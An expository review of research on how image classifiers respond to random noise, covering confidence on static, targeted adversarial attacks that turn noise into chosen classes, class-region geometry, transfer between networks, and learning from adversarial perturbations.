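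Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets. Five held photographs with category labels, among them CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The others held skin lesions, faces labelled with ages, and Amazon reviews. The test inputs differed from the training data in ways such as blur, added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and patients from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The classifier's average score runs from 0.5, for sets it can't distinguish, to 1. They then measured how far each network's predictions were from the constant solution.

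The predictions moved closer to the constant as the test sets became less familiar. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three training objectives. With one objective, the network predicts both a number and its margin of error, and that margin widened as the shift grew. If the outputs had simply shrunk towards zero, the margin would have narrowed.

Kang and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers. Trained weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions that training pictures occupy. In MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the activations of rotated or noisy pictures lay less in those directions, so multiplying by the weights gave smaller results, and the signal shrank further with each layer. Second, as the signal fades, the constants in each layer largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues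 replaced the activations near the end of a network with zeros, the output was close to the constant solution.

This lowers confidence through the last layer. Suppose the feature vector gives one of ten logits a lead of 5 over the other nine, and the constants are equal. The confidence is then 94%. If the feature vector shrinks to half its length, the lead falls to 2.5 and the confidence to 58%. At a tenth of the original length, the confidence is 15%.

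The constants may hold the label frequencies because the network learns the constants first. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes networks that learn the constant solution early in training, before they learn to tell inputs apart.

Other work also finds weaker features away from the data. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 without labels produce shorter feature vectors for CIFAR-100 pictures than for CIFAR-10 pictures. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derived a similar result for classifiers late in training, where a penalty on large weights drives the features of unfamiliar classes to zero. But the derivation relies on definitions that place unfamiliar features at right angles to those of the trained classes, so it doesn't cover static whose features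 happen to line up with those of the "frog" class.

Kang and colleagues reported exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits to cause errors, the activations grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. One would expect this if the alteration pushes the input in directions that the weights respond to.

The other exception, which is more worrying for studies of noise, was a network that estimated ages from photographs of faces. It behaved as predicted on blurred faces, but not on faces with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. As the noise increased, so did the network's activations and the ages it predicted. Kang and colleagues suspected that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, noise can count as strong evidence for a prediction whenever a network has learned to rely on fine texture.

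### Do the two results conflict?

Rocha and colleagues think both are correct in their own settings. They expect outputs to grow without limit in networks that predict a number from a few inputs without normalisation, and to return to a constant where softmax or normalisation layers impose bounds. I don't think that division is satisfactory for classifiers.

Softmax keeps every probability below 1, but Hein and colleagues proved that confidence can still approach 1. Batch normalisation does not prevent this at test time either.

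How an input moves away from the data better distinguishes the two results. Kang and colleagues backed their measurements with a mathematical analysis of deep ReLU networks without constants in the hidden layers, with inputs restricted to a ball of radius 1. In such a network, an input that strays from the few directions the weights respond to produces a weak output. But multiplying any input by 10 also multiplies all of its activations and logits by 10. So the same network's confidence can fall as a picture's content becomes unfamiliar and rise as its pixel values are scaled up.

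### Static within the valid pixel range

Pictures can't be scaled far because their pixel values are bounded. The theorem holds for rays that start at any picture, so we can start at plain grey and raise the contrast of uniform static around it. When every pixel has reached pure black or pure white, the static is only 1.7 times as far from grey as it was at first. Hein and colleagues noted that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images because of this limit. It makes no prediction about static within the valid pixel range, while Kang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts lower confidence than on test pictures, but not how much lower.

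High confidence is still easy to reach within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues took the scaled noise that had reached 99.9% confidence and clipped it back to valid pixel values. Confidence stayed above 95% for 98.7% of the MNIST inputs and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 inputs. At the median CIFAR-10 scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to full brightness, so a typical result is a nearly white picture with darker specks. The search also contributed to the high confidence, because it chose each input's brightness to make the network confident.

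Two comparable sets of measurements cover noise without such a search. Hein and colleagues blurred their noise slightly and stretched its contrast to fill the pixel range. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, repeated the comparison with newly trained networks and two kinds of noise, one of them uniform. The table gives mean confidence for networks with no special training against noise. FashionMNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

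| Test | Training data | Test pictures | Other datasets | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | MNIST | 99% | 49% to 82% | 46% |
| Hein and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 74% to 80% | 83% |
| Tang and colleagues | MNIST | 99% | 27% to 82% | 11% and 27% (uniform) |
| Tang and colleagues | FashionMNIST | 97% | 78% to 94% | 92% and 86% (uniform) |
| Tang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 77% to 86% | 86% and 87% (uniform) |
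| Tang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 83% | 48% to 57% | 92% and 75% (uniform) |

The MNIST rows fit the idea of a return to a constant. Confidence was highest on handwritten letters, which look most like digits, and fell to 11% on one kind of noise, close to the 10% of an even split across the ten digits. The CIFAR-10 rows fit much less well. Confidence was lower on noise than on test pictures, but about as high as on photographs of other things, or higher. On CIFAR-100, confidence was higher on one kind of noise than on the test pictures.

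It isn't clear whether the data or the network causes this difference. Both groups used the small LeNet for MNIST and residual networks for everything else. FashionMNIST has the same format as MNIST, yet its residual network had about 90% confidence on noise, which suggests that the network is the cause. But clothing also has texture, which digits mostly lack. The fully connected MNIST network from 2016 had 83% confidence on uniform noise, so training on small grey pictures of digits doesn't guarantee low confidence.

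Another test on CIFAR-10 gave more support to the idea that confidence fades. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, used Gaussian noise centred on mid-grey and clipped to the valid range. The classifier was more confident on a randomly chosen test image than on a randomly chosen noise image 91% of the time. The figure was 86% for house numbers and 83% for photographs from unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, so the noise was the easiest of the three to tell apart from test images by confidence.

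Ray and Tang and colleagues both used ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, so the type of network can't explain why their results differ. They used different noise and trained their networks differently. Ray's network classified 87% of test pictures correctly, and Tang and colleagues' classified 94%. Ray's figure comes from a single training run. Testing both networks on both kinds of noise would show whether the noise or the training caused the difference.

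## How can noise be pushed into any chosen class?

Classifiers mostly assign plain static to a few classes. In Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the network never confidently labelled static an airplane or a truck. A targeted attack, which optimises the input towards a class chosen in advance, can produce either label while the image still looks like static. Researchers have done this with a single gradient step, with many small gradient steps, and with simulated evolution.

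### One gradient step

The gradient of a class's probability lists, for each pixel, how fast the probability rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm that works out the weight changes during training, can also compute this gradient.

The appendix of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes the simplest attack. It starts from a Gaussian noise input x and moves it once along the gradient for the target class i:

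x + ε ∇ₓ p(y = i | x)

The step size is ε. If the network still doesn't classify the input as class i, the attacker draws a new x and tries again.

On CIFAR-10, a single try succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks. Airplanes were hardest, at 24.7%, which still means only about four tries on average. The truck result is surprising because the classifier had never confidently labeled plain noise as a truck. How often plain noise is assigned to a class is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to push noise into that class.

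The raw gradient has a practical drawback. For a softmax output, it equals

∇p_i = p_i (∇z_i − p_1 ∇z_1 − … − p_K ∇z_K)

If the network gives "frog" nearly all the probability for a noise image, p_i for "truck" is close to zero, and so is the gradient. Its direction is still useful, but the step is tiny unless ε is very large. One solution is to keep only the sign of each gradient component and move every pixel up or down by the same amount, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues made the airplane examples they published. The appendix gives no step size for the success rates, so they are hard to compare with those of other attacks.

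Goodfellow and colleagues expected that the method might work less well with more classes, because a step that raises the target class's score can also raise another class's score.

### Evolution

Evolutionary algorithms need only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients. Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which stores the best image found so far for every class. It repeatedly picks a stored image, mutates it at random, and runs the result through the network. If the mutant scores higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces that image. A mutant of the lizard image can therefore become the stored image for starfish, even if it scores worse as a lizard.

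The experiments encoded images in two ways. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately, with one number for a grey pixel and three for a coloured one. The numbers start as uniform noise. At first each has a 10% chance of mutating, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations.

The indirect encoding stores a small compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Its units apply functions such as sines and Gaussians, so one mutation can alter the whole image, and the results tend to be symmetrical or repetitive.

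On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, was harder. The direct encoding reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 classes it found images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7% on photographs that it classified correctly.

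Even CPPNs did badly on cats and dogs, which take up many of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the large number of cat and dog photographs might have made the network harder to fool there. They also suggested that having many similar classes might make a high softmax probability harder to reach, which is close to Goodfellow and colleagues' worry about accidental gains. To get a high probability for "Japanese spaniel", an image must score well for that breed and badly for the very similar Blenheim spaniel.

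Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) found in *SPOOF* that the gap between 21.59% and 88.11% mostly reflected how long the search ran, rather than static being a poor starting point when there are many classes. They repeated both experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, first with the original budgets and then with 50,000 evaluations per class. The table shows the median confidence over the 1,000 target classes.

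| Network | Direct, 8,000 evaluations | Direct, 50,000 | CPPN, 2,000 | CPPN, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26% | 99.9% | 91% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 29% | 80% | 52% | 82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95% | 99.5% | 79% | 92% |

CPPNs did better than the direct encoding on AlexNet and ResNet-50 with the smaller budget, but their advantage nearly or entirely disappeared with the larger one. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the direct encoding did better with both budgets.

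Gupta and colleagues also showed that the search doesn't need a population of images. Their method, SPOOF, starts from a black image and repeatedly tries a random value for one randomly chosen pixel and colour channel. It keeps the change only if the network's confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 97% on AlexNet, 98% on ResNet-50 and 99.6% on ViT-B/16, and the method had changed 1% to 4% of the image. On an MNIST network, it reached 99.68%.

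Some failures don't show up in these medians. The mean for AlexNet was only 75%, and SPOOF failed to reach about 11% of the target classes. SPOOF, which changes one pixel at a time, also worked less well when it started from random pixels than from a black or white image.

### Repeated gradient ascent

An attacker can use the gradient to improve all the pixels at once instead of guessing. Nguyen and colleagues also tried this on AlexNet, starting from the average ImageNet picture with very faint noise added. They followed the gradient until confidence reached 99.99%, and the images were still mostly unrecognisable.

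Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from uniform static. Their procedure repeats two steps:

1. Move the image a little along the gradient of log p_i.
2. Set any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

The search stops when the network gives the target class a probability of more than 90%. Taking the logarithm removes the factor p_i from the gradient, so the search doesn't stall when the target starts with almost no probability. Clipping keeps the image within the valid pixel range, so the attack doesn't depend on the extreme pixel values in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

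Salvatore and colleagues used this procedure on a wide residual network with 94.78% test accuracy. They collected images for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the images still looked like noise.

The target doesn't have to be a meaningful category. Salvatore and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. They used gradient ascent to find noise-like images that scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", and others that did so for a string of random letters.

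Some networks are much harder to push. Training a network on attacked pictures can make it more resistant, and Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of resistance. The squared distance between the original static and the image that the search reached ranged from close to zero to about 600. Two independent pieces of uniform static are 512 apart on this measure, so in the hardest cases the attack changed the static more than replacing it with fresh static would have.

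### Why a random step of the same length fails

Adding Gaussian noise to Gaussian noise produces more Gaussian noise, with a somewhat larger standard deviation. If the network almost never labels such noise an airplane, adding more random noise is unlikely to produce that label.

The same point follows from looking at how a step changes the logits. Suppose the target's logit is 5 below the leading one, and let g be the gradient of the difference between them. For a short step s, the difference changes by about g · s, or

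length of g × length of s × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two. A step along the gradient has cos θ = 1. For a random direction in n dimensions, cos θ averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.018 for the 3,072 pixel values of CIFAR-10. If a gradient step closes the whole gap of 5, a random step of the same length typically changes it by only 0.09, because most of its pixel changes cancel, as they do in a linear classifier. Half the time it makes the gap wider.

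Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved how rarely random changes succeed when the boundary between two classes is flat. Suppose the boundary is a distance ε from the input, and we pick a random point from a ball of radius δ around the input. The chance that the point lies across the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

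In 3,072 dimensions, the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁹² if the ball's radius is twice the length of the shortest route, and still at most 1 in 10 million if the radius is ten times that length.

They compared this with networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes and cats. A gradient-based attack could change the label of about 90% of test pictures. For each of those pictures, they then tried 2,000 random changes up to several times as long as the successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 worked for

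- 0.17% of the pictures at up to twice the length
- 2.57% at up to five times the length
- 40.57% at up to ten times the length

Targeted directions are far more effective, but the last figure is much higher than the flat-boundary formula allows. Even with 2,000 tries, the formula predicts success for at most about 1 picture in 5,000. Real boundaries may curve towards the picture, and many of the gradient attacks probably didn't take the shortest route, because each followed a single direction. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why random steps do badly than for estimating how often they succeed.

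These tests started from photographs, but the formula also applies to static, as long as it is some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also analysed a case in which typical inputs lie next to the boundary. In that case, the probability that a random change succeeds doesn't shrink to zero, however many dimensions there are.

Random changes are also a poor substitute for targeted ones in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits with random changes to every pixel, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of digits altered by a gradient step. Without the random changes in training, the error rate was 89.4%. Training on digits altered by a gradient step reduced it to 17.9%.

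### How large is a class region?

Gradient attacks could succeed this reliably only if nearly every starting point had a path to every class. This suggests that each class region, the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class with high confidence, extends widely through the input space. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured this in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* by taking random flat slices through that space.

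In three dimensions, a random line will almost always hit a given plane, but it will almost always miss another line. More generally, two randomly placed flat objects in D dimensions usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least D. So we can estimate an object's unknown dimension by cutting through the space with random slices of increasing dimension until they start to hit it.

Fort and colleagues did this as follows:

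1. Choose a training picture X₀ from a class other than the target.
2. Choose d random directions at right angles to one another. Together with X₀, they define a slice.
3. Search within the slice for the image with the highest target probability. The search adjusts d numbers θ in X₀ + θM, where the rows of M are the chosen directions.
4. Repeat this with new slices and different values of d. Find the value d* at which the target probability typically reaches 50%.

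The effective dimension of the class region is then D − d*.

For a residual network with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the region assigned to each of the ten classes had an effective dimension above 3,000, out of a possible 3,072. An attacker who can move only in about 70 random directions can therefore still reach any class. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, later put the number needed at around ten. In the earlier study, Fort and colleagues found that drawing the starting images from a different source had no effect. When each direction changed a single pixel value, the attack needed somewhat more directions, but the difference was small compared with 3,072. This fits SPOOF's success with so few pixels.

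Class regions aren't flat, so the argument about lines and planes needs a more general notion of dimension. Imagine a unit sphere around X₀, and mark every direction in which the region lies. If S is the marked set and g is a vector of n independent standard normal numbers, with n = D, the Gaussian width of S is

w(S) = average over g of the largest value of g · x for x in S

A theorem by Gordon shows that a random d-dimensional slice through X₀ will probably miss the region if the width w(S) is well below √(D − d). The squared width therefore acts as the region's dimension, and for a flat object it gives the ordinary dimension.

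The effective dimension fell when Fort and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, which forced the network to memorise arbitrary answers. It rose as the training set grew from 250 pictures to the full 50,000, and rose again when they added altered copies of the pictures. They suggested that extra examples may join regions that were previously separate.

Averaging the predictions of several networks lowered the effective dimension. For small ensembles, d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. We'd expect this if an image has to lie in all of their class regions and each network adds its own constraints. The constraints make an attack harder but don't prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against the average of three ImageNet networks with different designs, and after 4,000 generations the images still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000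 classes.

Salvatore and colleagues measured dimension differently. They looked at how widely the end points of their gradient searches were spread, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is along a single line and D if it is equal in every direction. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a ratio of about 3,060 for its class regions, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. Fort and colleagues had reported a participation ratio of about 260 for the photographs, so the exact figure clearly depends on the method, but both are tiny next to 3,060.

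Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions coped better with random noise and other common distortions. Salvatore and colleagues found that the networks most resistant to targeted attacks had the lowest-dimensional regions, with a participation ratio of around 250. I think these findings are compatible, because Sutton and colleagues' experiments show that a network can withstand large random changes and still fail under a small targeted one. The two kinds of robustness therefore need not go with the same geometry.

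### What effective dimension leaves out

The figure "3,000 out of 3,072" does not mean that the airplane region fills nearly all of the input space. All ten classes have similar figures, and their regions can't overlap at a threshold of 50%.

Effective dimension also doesn't measure how likely noise is to land in a region. Suppose a class region is everything beyond a flat boundary 10 units from the all-zero image. Almost any line through that image crosses the boundary, so d* is 1 and the effective dimension is 3,071. But a standard Gaussian noise input has less than a 1 in 10²³ chance of landing beyond the boundary.

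A high effective dimension mainly means that the region takes up a wide range of directions as seen from the starting picture, X₀. A solid ball in this space has all 3,072 dimensions in the everyday sense. But if its radius is a tenth of the distance from X₀ to its centre, only slices with about 3,040 dimensions or more will reliably hit it, so its effective dimension is about 31. For an effective dimension of 3,000, the radius would have to be almost 99% of that distance.

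The participation ratio has a similar limitation. Points spread evenly along 3,072 perpendicular lines would have the maximum ratio, although the lines have no volume. The searches in Salvatore and colleagues' experiment also started from uniform static, which varies equally in every direction. If the searches stop after a short distance, their end points will keep most of that variation. The high ratio shows that the region has points near static of every kind. The ratio alone doesn't establish Salvatore and colleagues' broader conclusion, which may well be true, that networks confidently assign exponentially many more inputs to a class than people do. They drew that conclusion because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

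### One change for many images

Fort's 2023 experiments provide a different kind of evidence that targets are easy to reach. Fort looked for a single pattern P that would send many images to different chosen classes at once, rather than a separate change for each image. Fort assigned each image a random ImageNet class as its target, then used ordinary gradient descent to reduce the average error over all the images.

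With a ResNet-50 and images of 224 by 224 pixels, 200 steps were enough to send every image in batches of up to about 160 to its own target class. Noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the real pictures was just as easy to attack. However, the patterns changed pixels more than researchers usually allow in adversarial examples.

Fort used this to estimate how many separate confident regions surround an image. If each region has one of C classes at random, a given change sends n images to their target classes with probability 1/Cⁿ. An attacker would then need about Cⁿ regions to choose from, or 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000 classes and 100 images. The estimate is very rough because it assumes that the classes around different images are random and independent.

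Larger ensembles allowed fewer simultaneous attacks, in line with their lower effective dimension. Networks trained on random labels also had class regions of lower effective dimension in the 2022 experiments, but were easier to attack on many images at once. Perhaps memorising arbitrary labels creates many small, closely spaced regions that random slices often miss but an unrestricted search can find, though neither paper tested this.

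Simultaneous attacks also show the limits of the linear explanation of fooling images. In a purely linear classifier, adding P changes each class's logit by the same amount for every image. If some P turns one piece of static into a ship and another into a truck, no P can turn the first into a truck and the second into a ship. With 100 images and random targets, at least one pair would almost certainly have targets that no P could satisfy. A deep network may be close to linear over a short step, but Fort's attacks could succeed only because the same P affects its logits differently for different pieces of static.

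## Why do attacked noise inputs form structured clusters?

A targeted attack on static can produce visible patterns in the images, such as bars or repeated shapes, and can separate their feature vectors into groups, one for each target class. Either effect can occur without the other. After a gradient attack, static usually still looks like static, but its feature vectors separate by target class.

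### Patterns in the pixels

Nguyen and colleagues saw clear patterns in the images they evolved with CPPNs. Images that LeNet classified as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it classified as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Similar patterns appeared in 50 other runs. On ImageNet, a "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and a "baseball" image had red stitching on white.

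They argued that evolution finds features that are distinctive of a class. To score well as a starfish, an image only has to contain something that separates starfish from the other 999 categories. If orange on blue is enough, adding five arms doesn't improve the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributing the geometric structure to assumptions built into the search method, since plain Gaussian noise had fooled MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers without any such structure. The CPPNs that Nguyen and colleagues used tend to draw symmetrical, repetitive shapes whatever the target. Their own results partly support the objection, because their direct encoding fooled the MNIST network just as well with images that looked like static.

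However, the search method doesn't fully explain the patterns. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the extra copies of a repeated shape, the network's confidence fell slightly in many cases. The CPPN made repetition easy to produce, but the copies also raised the network's confidence.

Images can also look alike because MAP-Elites can breed the images for several classes from one parent. In one run, the images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, and in another run, the images for the same three classes shared a different pattern. Images from a single run may form visible groups because they are related, so a fair comparison needs images from independent runs.

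### Do the patterns fool another network?

If the patterns mark real features of a class, they should also work on a network that wasn't used in the search. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training two MNIST networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They evolved 300 CPPN images for each network and tested them on the other.

On average, the two networks gave the same label to 46.0% of the images. For 27.3% of the images, they agreed and were both more than 99% confident. If equal numbers of images were meant to be each of the ten digits, a network that ignored the patterns would agree on about 10% of them, even if it labelled every image a 5.

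The same test with two ImageNet networks gave 64.4% agreement, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance among 1,000 classes. Both networks were more than 99% confident on only 6.1% of the images. Agreement between different designs was lower but still far above chance. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet.

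The patterns therefore contain something that separately trained networks recognise. But evolution also exploited quirks of the network used in the search. More than half of the MNIST images failed to transfer, and when the two MNIST networks agreed, the one used in the search was more confident 92.2% of the time.

Images for 9, 6 and 2 transferred best, and independent runs often arrived at similar designs for them. Shared ancestry can't explain this similarity, but the CPPN can in part, because every run used one. The most reasonable reading is that the search method determines which kinds of marks are available, such as bars and repeated curves, and the classifier determines which mark goes with which digit. Nguyen and colleagues ran the transfer test only on CPPN images, so it doesn't settle what happens with static.

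Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that different networks agree on wrong labels because networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, whose weights stay about the same when the training examples change. An attack that follows one network's weights would then roughly follow another's too.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the linear explanation by altering MNIST digits to fool a maxout network and showing them to two simpler classifiers. When softmax regression also misclassified a digit, it gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. The difference fits the linear explanation, because softmax regression is itself linear. Some agreement would occur anyway, because almost any classifier is likely to mistake an altered 4 for a 9. Attacked static would be a cleaner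 test, since it contains no original digit.

### Small shifts that pixel distances barely show

Feature vectors can form clear groups even when the images show no visible pattern. Suppose we have two groups of CIFAR-sized noise images, in which each of the 3,072 pixel values is Gaussian with variance 1. An attack adds one fixed pattern to every image in group A and another, 10 units away from the first, to every image in group B.

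The typical (root-mean-square) pixel distances are then

within a group: √(2 × 3,072) = 78.4

between groups: √(2 × 3,072 + 10²) = 79.0

Individual distances vary by about 1 unit, which is more than the difference between these two figures. If we pick one pair from the same group and another pair from different groups, the second pair is closer together about a third of the time. A plot or clustering method that relies on pixel distances would hardly detect the groups.

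Along the line joining the two centres, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only 1, and the centres are 10 apart. A boundary halfway between them would put about one input in 3.5 million on the wrong side.

A network that keeps this direction and discards most of the others makes the groups visible. The table shows the typical distances for different numbers of perpendicular directions kept, counting the line between the centres as one of them.

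| Directions kept | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 10.1 |

The patterns can also be so faint that a person would be unlikely to see them. If they are at right angles to each other and equally long, each has a length of 7.1, or a typical change of 0.13 per pixel, against noise with a standard deviation of 1.

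The network is likely to keep the relevant directions, because a gradient attack selects the ones that affect its logits most.

### What a successful attack guarantees

Some separation in feature space follows directly from the attack's objective. Suppose we push static towards "truck" or "frog" and stop once the network is 90% confident. The target's logit must then exceed every other logit by at least ln 9, or 2.2. In terms of the feature vector h, this means that for static pushed towards "truck",

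(w_truck − w_frog) · h + b_truck − b_frog ≥ 2.2

For static pushed towards "frog", the same quantity is at most −2.2. Between the two groups there is an empty gap with a width of at least

4.4 / (length of w_truck − w_frog)

If the attack continues to 99.99% confidence, the 4.4 becomes 18.4. This holds for any softmax network, including one with random weights or one trained on meaningless labels. If the feature vectors of attacked static separate by target class, this mainly confirms that the attack worked.

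The guarantee establishes a gap between groups, but it doesn't make any group compact. With ten classes, it constrains at most nine independent directions, so in a network whose feature vector has 512 numbers, a target group could still spread widely across the other 503 directions or break into pieces.

Attacked static also isn't necessarily near real pictures. Real trucks and static pushed towards "truck" both lie on the truck side of the gap, but they could be far apart there. If they occupied the same small region, that would reveal something about how the network represents static.

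Subgroups within a target class aren't automatic either, but they can simply reflect the classes the inputs started in. An attack that stops as soon as it reaches its threshold leaves each input near the boundary with its starting class. Static first classified as "frog" and static first classified as "bird" might therefore form two subgroups of "truck". To check, an experimenter can colour the points by starting class and continue the attack to a higher confidence. Subgroups that remain and don't match the starting classes would suggest that the network has several distinct ways to recognise a truck.

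The attack never used the second network's weights, so its objective doesn't guarantee that groups will appear there. Transfer to the second network is therefore better evidence than separation in the first that the attack has added something related to the classes.

### Do attacks add real features of the target class?

The change an attack adds to an input is called a perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that perturbations contain patterns that people can't make sense of but that help predict the class of real pictures.

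Their theory can be stated for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is a function f that turns a picture into a number. It is useful if the average of y × f(x) over the data is positive, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst small change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. As *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) summarises the theory, perturbations transfer because different networks rely on the same non-robust features, so a perturbation containing those features fools more than one network.

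To test the theory, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures until a network assigned each one to a target class, then relabelled each with its target. A photograph of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but carried the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, such as every dog becoming a cat and every cat a bird. A new network that learned from the visible content would call dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The team reported that the network they trained reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in a post also titled *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

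In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) extended the test to uniform noise. They pushed the noise towards randomly chosen classes, trained a new network on the results and tested it on real pictures. Before then, the network had never seen a digit, a piece of clothing or a photograph. The table shows its accuracy for attacks that limited the total length of the perturbation, along with results for altered pictures.

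| Test pictures | Trained on altered pictures, random targets | Trained on altered pictures, fixed rule | Trained on attacked static |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The new networks learned something about digits and clothing from attacked noise inputs. Even when the attack could change at most ten pixels, they reached 33.2% accuracy on MNIST. Training on more of these inputs raised accuracy further in several cases but made little difference in others. All these accuracies were far below those of normally trained networks, so the new networks learned only part of what the original network had learned.

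On CIFAR-10, the method failed completely. Kumano and colleagues suggested that static may be too different from photographs for a network to extract features that work on both. The perturbations were also weaker relative to the noise, at about 1.6% of the noise vector's length, compared with 12% on MNIST. That can't be the whole reason, because accuracy was still 9.7% with another of their attacks, which limited the change to each pixel instead and allowed perturbations up to 17% as long as the CIFAR-10 noise vector.

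Clear clusters can form in the attacked CIFAR-10 network despite this failure, because static pushed towards "truck" must still separate there from static pushed towards "frog". The clusters therefore don't show that a new network could learn anything about real trucks or frogs from the perturbations.

### How a perturbation can contain training data

Kumano and colleagues also gave a mathematical explanation for why learning from perturbations can work. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, whose training inputs x_1, …, x_N are almost at right angles to one another. After long training, its decision boundary is linear. The perturbation that pushes an input towards class +1 most efficiently is then proportional to

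λ_1 y_1 x_1 + λ_2 y_2 x_2 + … + λ_N y_N x_N

where every λ is positive. This is a weighted sum of the training examples in class +1 minus a weighted sum of those in class −1. Attacks towards −1 use the same pattern with the opposite sign.

A new network can recover such a pattern from noise because the noise averages out. Suppose we have 60,000 MNIST-sized noise inputs, with pixels drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and the attack adds to each a pattern of length 2 whose sign matches a random target label. If we multiply each input by its label and average the results, the pattern keeps its full length, while the noise shrinks from a length of about 16 in each input to 0.07 in the average.

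An artificial experiment confirmed the theory. The "real" data were 1,000 noise images with 10,000 pixels each and random labels, which the original network memorised. A new network was then trained on 10,000 fresh noise images that had been attacked. It correctly labelled 99% of the original 1,000 images, which it had never seen. Without the perturbations, its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

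The labels in that experiment were random, so no real features distinguished the two classes. The perturbations instead carried information about what the original network had memorised. Class information in a perturbation can therefore reflect an arbitrary division of the inputs.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, makes a related objection. It describes training a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to 63.1% test accuracy, and using it to mislabel unaltered photographs. Another network could still learn to classify correctly from those wrong labels. The reply concludes that such experiments are a form of distillation, in which one model's knowledge passes to another through data the first model helped create.

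In the tests on static, the target labels were random, so they couldn't pass on any knowledge by themselves. But the original network's gradients created the perturbations, which could pass on knowledge. The objection therefore still applies to the source of the information, though it doesn't make the MNIST result trivial, because that information was enough to classify some real digits.

A later paper relaxes the requirement that training inputs be at right angles. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in a sufficiently wide two-layer network, the perturbation for an input x is roughly parallel to

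Φ(x, x_1) y_1 x_1 + Φ(x, x_2) y_2 x_2 + … + Φ(x, x_N) y_N x_N

This formula is for the paper's simplest training objective. With ReLU units, Φ(x, x_k) is the probability that a randomly initialised hidden unit is active for both x and the training example x_k, so examples similar to x get more weight.

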